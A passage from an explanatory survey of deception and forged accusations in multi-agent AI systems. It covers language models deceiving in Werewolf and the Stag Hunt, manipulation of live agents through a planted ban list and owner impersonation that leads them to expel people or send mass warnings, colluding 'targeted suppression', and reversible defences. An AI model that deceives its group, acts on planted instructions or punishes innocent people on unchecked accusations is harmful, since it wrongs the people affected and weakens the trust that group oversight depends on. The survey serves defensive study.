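If the observer is only 20% sure, the chance is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 18%. Suspicion of the target should therefore rise after an accusation from a trusted player and fall after one from a distrusted player. The larger open models roughly followed this pattern with wolves. The smallest ones became more suspicious of the target even when they distrusted the accuser.

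The six closed models, which included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were better at telling wolves from villagers before the accusation. Their suspicion of wolves who made direct accusations also rose by 0.50. But a wolf who had won their trust could still turn them against its target. An adversary could exploit this by first being reliable in small matters, as Claude was in Payne's crisis games.

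The last row of the table suggests the opposite exploit. When a closed model wrongly distrusted an honest villager, that villager's accusations made the accused player look more innocent. A wolf could therefore protect itself by discrediting the player most likely to expose it.

The team describes the test of closed models as preliminary. The study also covers only one game, in which players expect accusations all the time, and it measures beliefs rather than votes. Each model saw its own earlier rating before reporting a change, which may have kept its answers close to that rating.

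### Groups that stop cooperating

A hostile agent can also do damage by making the others distrust each other in general. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had four language models play the Stag Hunt, in which each player announces one word and then chooses to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts a hare, those who hunted the stag get nothing. A player who hunts a hare always gets 3 points.

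In some games, one player always announced "stag" and then hunted a hare. Full cooperation necessarily fell from 77% of rounds to zero, because a single refusal prevents it. The honest players' choices are more informative. They cooperated in 98% of their choices in the first round, only 43% in the second, and about half across all five rounds.

The honest players who gave up on the stag were right to, since they could no longer catch it. Models that usually kept cooperating earned 0.45 points per round, while those that usually switched to hares earned 2.42. The honest players could not expel the deceiver, so they could protect themselves only if they also stopped cooperating with each other.

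Cooperation also collapsed in some games without a deceiver. All four players cooperated in 5% of rounds when the researchers told them that they could see only their neighbours' messages, but in every round when the researchers hid the same messages without telling them. El Mir and colleagues think the players who knew about the hidden messages worried about what those messages might contain.

However, the two versions of the instructions differed in other ways. The version that mentioned visibility also told players to consider whether it was safe to cooperate, and the other version left out the number of players. Even when players could see every message, full cooperation was 70% with the first version and 100% with the second, so part of the collapse probably came from the wording.

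### Agents that punish the wrong person

If agents can expel members of a group, honest agents can remove a deceiver, but someone can also use forged accusations to get an innocent member expelled. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports attacks by researchers on live AI agents that could use email and a chat server. In one attack, a researcher who did not own the targeted agent planted a list of banned members and their alleged offences in a document that the agent treated as its rules. When the researcher asked the agent to enforce the bans, it removed people from the server, including other researchers.

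In another test, a researcher posed as the agent's owner and claimed that a named person was trying to harm him. The agent emailed a warning to its entire mailing list and beyond. These are single cases, and agents in the same project refused several other manipulations, including a request to spread a malicious message to other agents. But the cases show that a forger may not need a technical trick when an agent acts on accusations without checking them.

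A forger can also work slowly. *GroupGuard* (2026) describes "targeted suppression", in which several colluding agents keep casting doubt on one member, whether or not that member is right, until the group no longer believes it. A cumulative test adds up these complaints just as it adds up small forged readings.

Automatic defenses also raise false alarms when no one provokes them. The defense in *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) detected about 94% of attacks on groups of agents and had a false-alarm rate of about 3.5%. If a defense with that rate isolated an agent at the first alarm, and its errors were independent, an innocent agent would have about a 50% chance of being isolated within 20 messages. Someone trying to frame the agent could presumably get it isolated sooner.

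### Testing for provoked false alarms

Developers usually measure how many harmful requests a filter catches and how many harmless ones it rejects. The second measurement is a poor guide to how easily an attacker can provoke false alarms. The image filters that Shi and colleagues tested rejected almost no ordinary photographs but about 80% of the altered ones. A useful test therefore needs an adversary who tries to get innocent people blocked.

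Such a test would at least show an operator how far to trust an alarm. If a filter is easy to provoke, its alarm might still be good enough reason to hide a doubtful picture, but it would be a poor reason to close someone's account. Fixing the weakness is harder, because a developer could train the filter to ignore text or image changes that attackers have used, but attackers could look for new ones. They might also try to hide harmful material in whatever the filter has learned to ignore.

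Zhang, Xiong and Mao advise users who get many refusals to inspect what their software is sending. Services could make this easier by showing users the exact text the filter rejected, including anything the template added, but that would also help people trying to find the threshold.

### Weighing the accuser's interest

The Werewolf results are a reason to ask who is making an accusation and what they would gain if others believed it. The motive is obvious when a merchant reports a rival's customers as intruders. It is harder to identify in Werewolf, where everyone has a reason to accuse someone, so the observer has to work out which side the accuser is on.

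A record of past accuracy could help, but such records are hard to keep for groups of agents. *MiniRep* (2026) points out that online marketplaces can rate a seller because buyers see how each sale turned out. When agents debate a question, observers see only the group's final answer, not how much each agent contributed. A hostile agent can also steer the group to an answer that looks reasonable but is wrong, and keep its good reputation.

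The defender should also check that the accuser is who it claims to be. In another test from *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher emailed two agents, claimed to be their owner, and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. The agents rightly refused to believe this, but they checked by sending a question to the supposedly stolen account, where the impostor would have answered if the story had been true. They also rejected every other proof the researcher offered, so a real owner who had lost those accounts would have had no way to regain their trust.

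### Reversible first responses

A defender can't always tell a forged accusation from a real one, so it can start with a response that is easy to undo. The draft *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common way for AI agents to report their condition. An alert first marks an agent as under review, and a coordinator then quarantines it or returns it to normal. The system also records who set each status, which would help identify anyone who repeatedly makes false accusations. A safety filter's report takes priority over the agent's own, which helps if a hostile agent is lying about its condition but also means that an innocent agent cannot clear itself by objecting.

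Suppose a defender receives alerts about 100 agents, and 20 of the alerts are real. If it expels all 100 agents, it expels 80 innocent ones. If it reviews each case first, and each review has a 90% chance of being right, on average it expels 8 innocent agents and lets 2 hostile ones return. The other 72 innocent agents lose only the time the review takes.

A forger can still exploit that lost time. If a review takes ten minutes and the agent must stop during it, six false alerts an hour will keep the agent idle all day. Letting the agent continue during the review avoids this, but also lets a hostile agent continue. The defender could ignore an accuser after several false alerts, but that would not help if someone had tricked a legitimate filter into raising them.

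Another reversible response is to give a suspect's views less weight without excluding it. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) model groups in which each agent combines its starting view with what the others say. If the other agents have no lasting attachment to their starting views, a single agent that never changes its mind eventually persuades them all. The remedies the researchers consider include adding honest agents, making agents more stubborn, and trusting likely adversaries less. Too much stubbornness prevents agreement, so the researchers propose adjusting trust during the discussion.

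Their formulas show the size of the effect in an example with five agents who all hear each other. One agent never changes its opinion, and the other four give equal weight to their own starting views and to the group. If the four give the stubborn agent a quarter of the attention they give to the group, it determines 20% of each one's final opinion. If they cut that share to a twentieth, it determines only about 5%. The others can start listening to the agent again if it turns out to be innocent, but colluding agents could use the same mechanism to reduce a rival's influence by repeatedly casting doubt on it.

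Reviews also take up computing capacity that innocent agents need. In *From Shield to Target* (2026), an attack that overloaded the safety check on one agent made other agents, which no filter had flagged, wait between 113 and 146 seconds and complete 23.3% less work. A time limit on each check would shorten the queue, but the defender would have to decide whether an agent goes back to work or stays suspended when time runs out. A hostile agent could prolong its own check if the rule lets agents go back to work, and a forger could prolong an innocent agent's check if the rule keeps them suspended.
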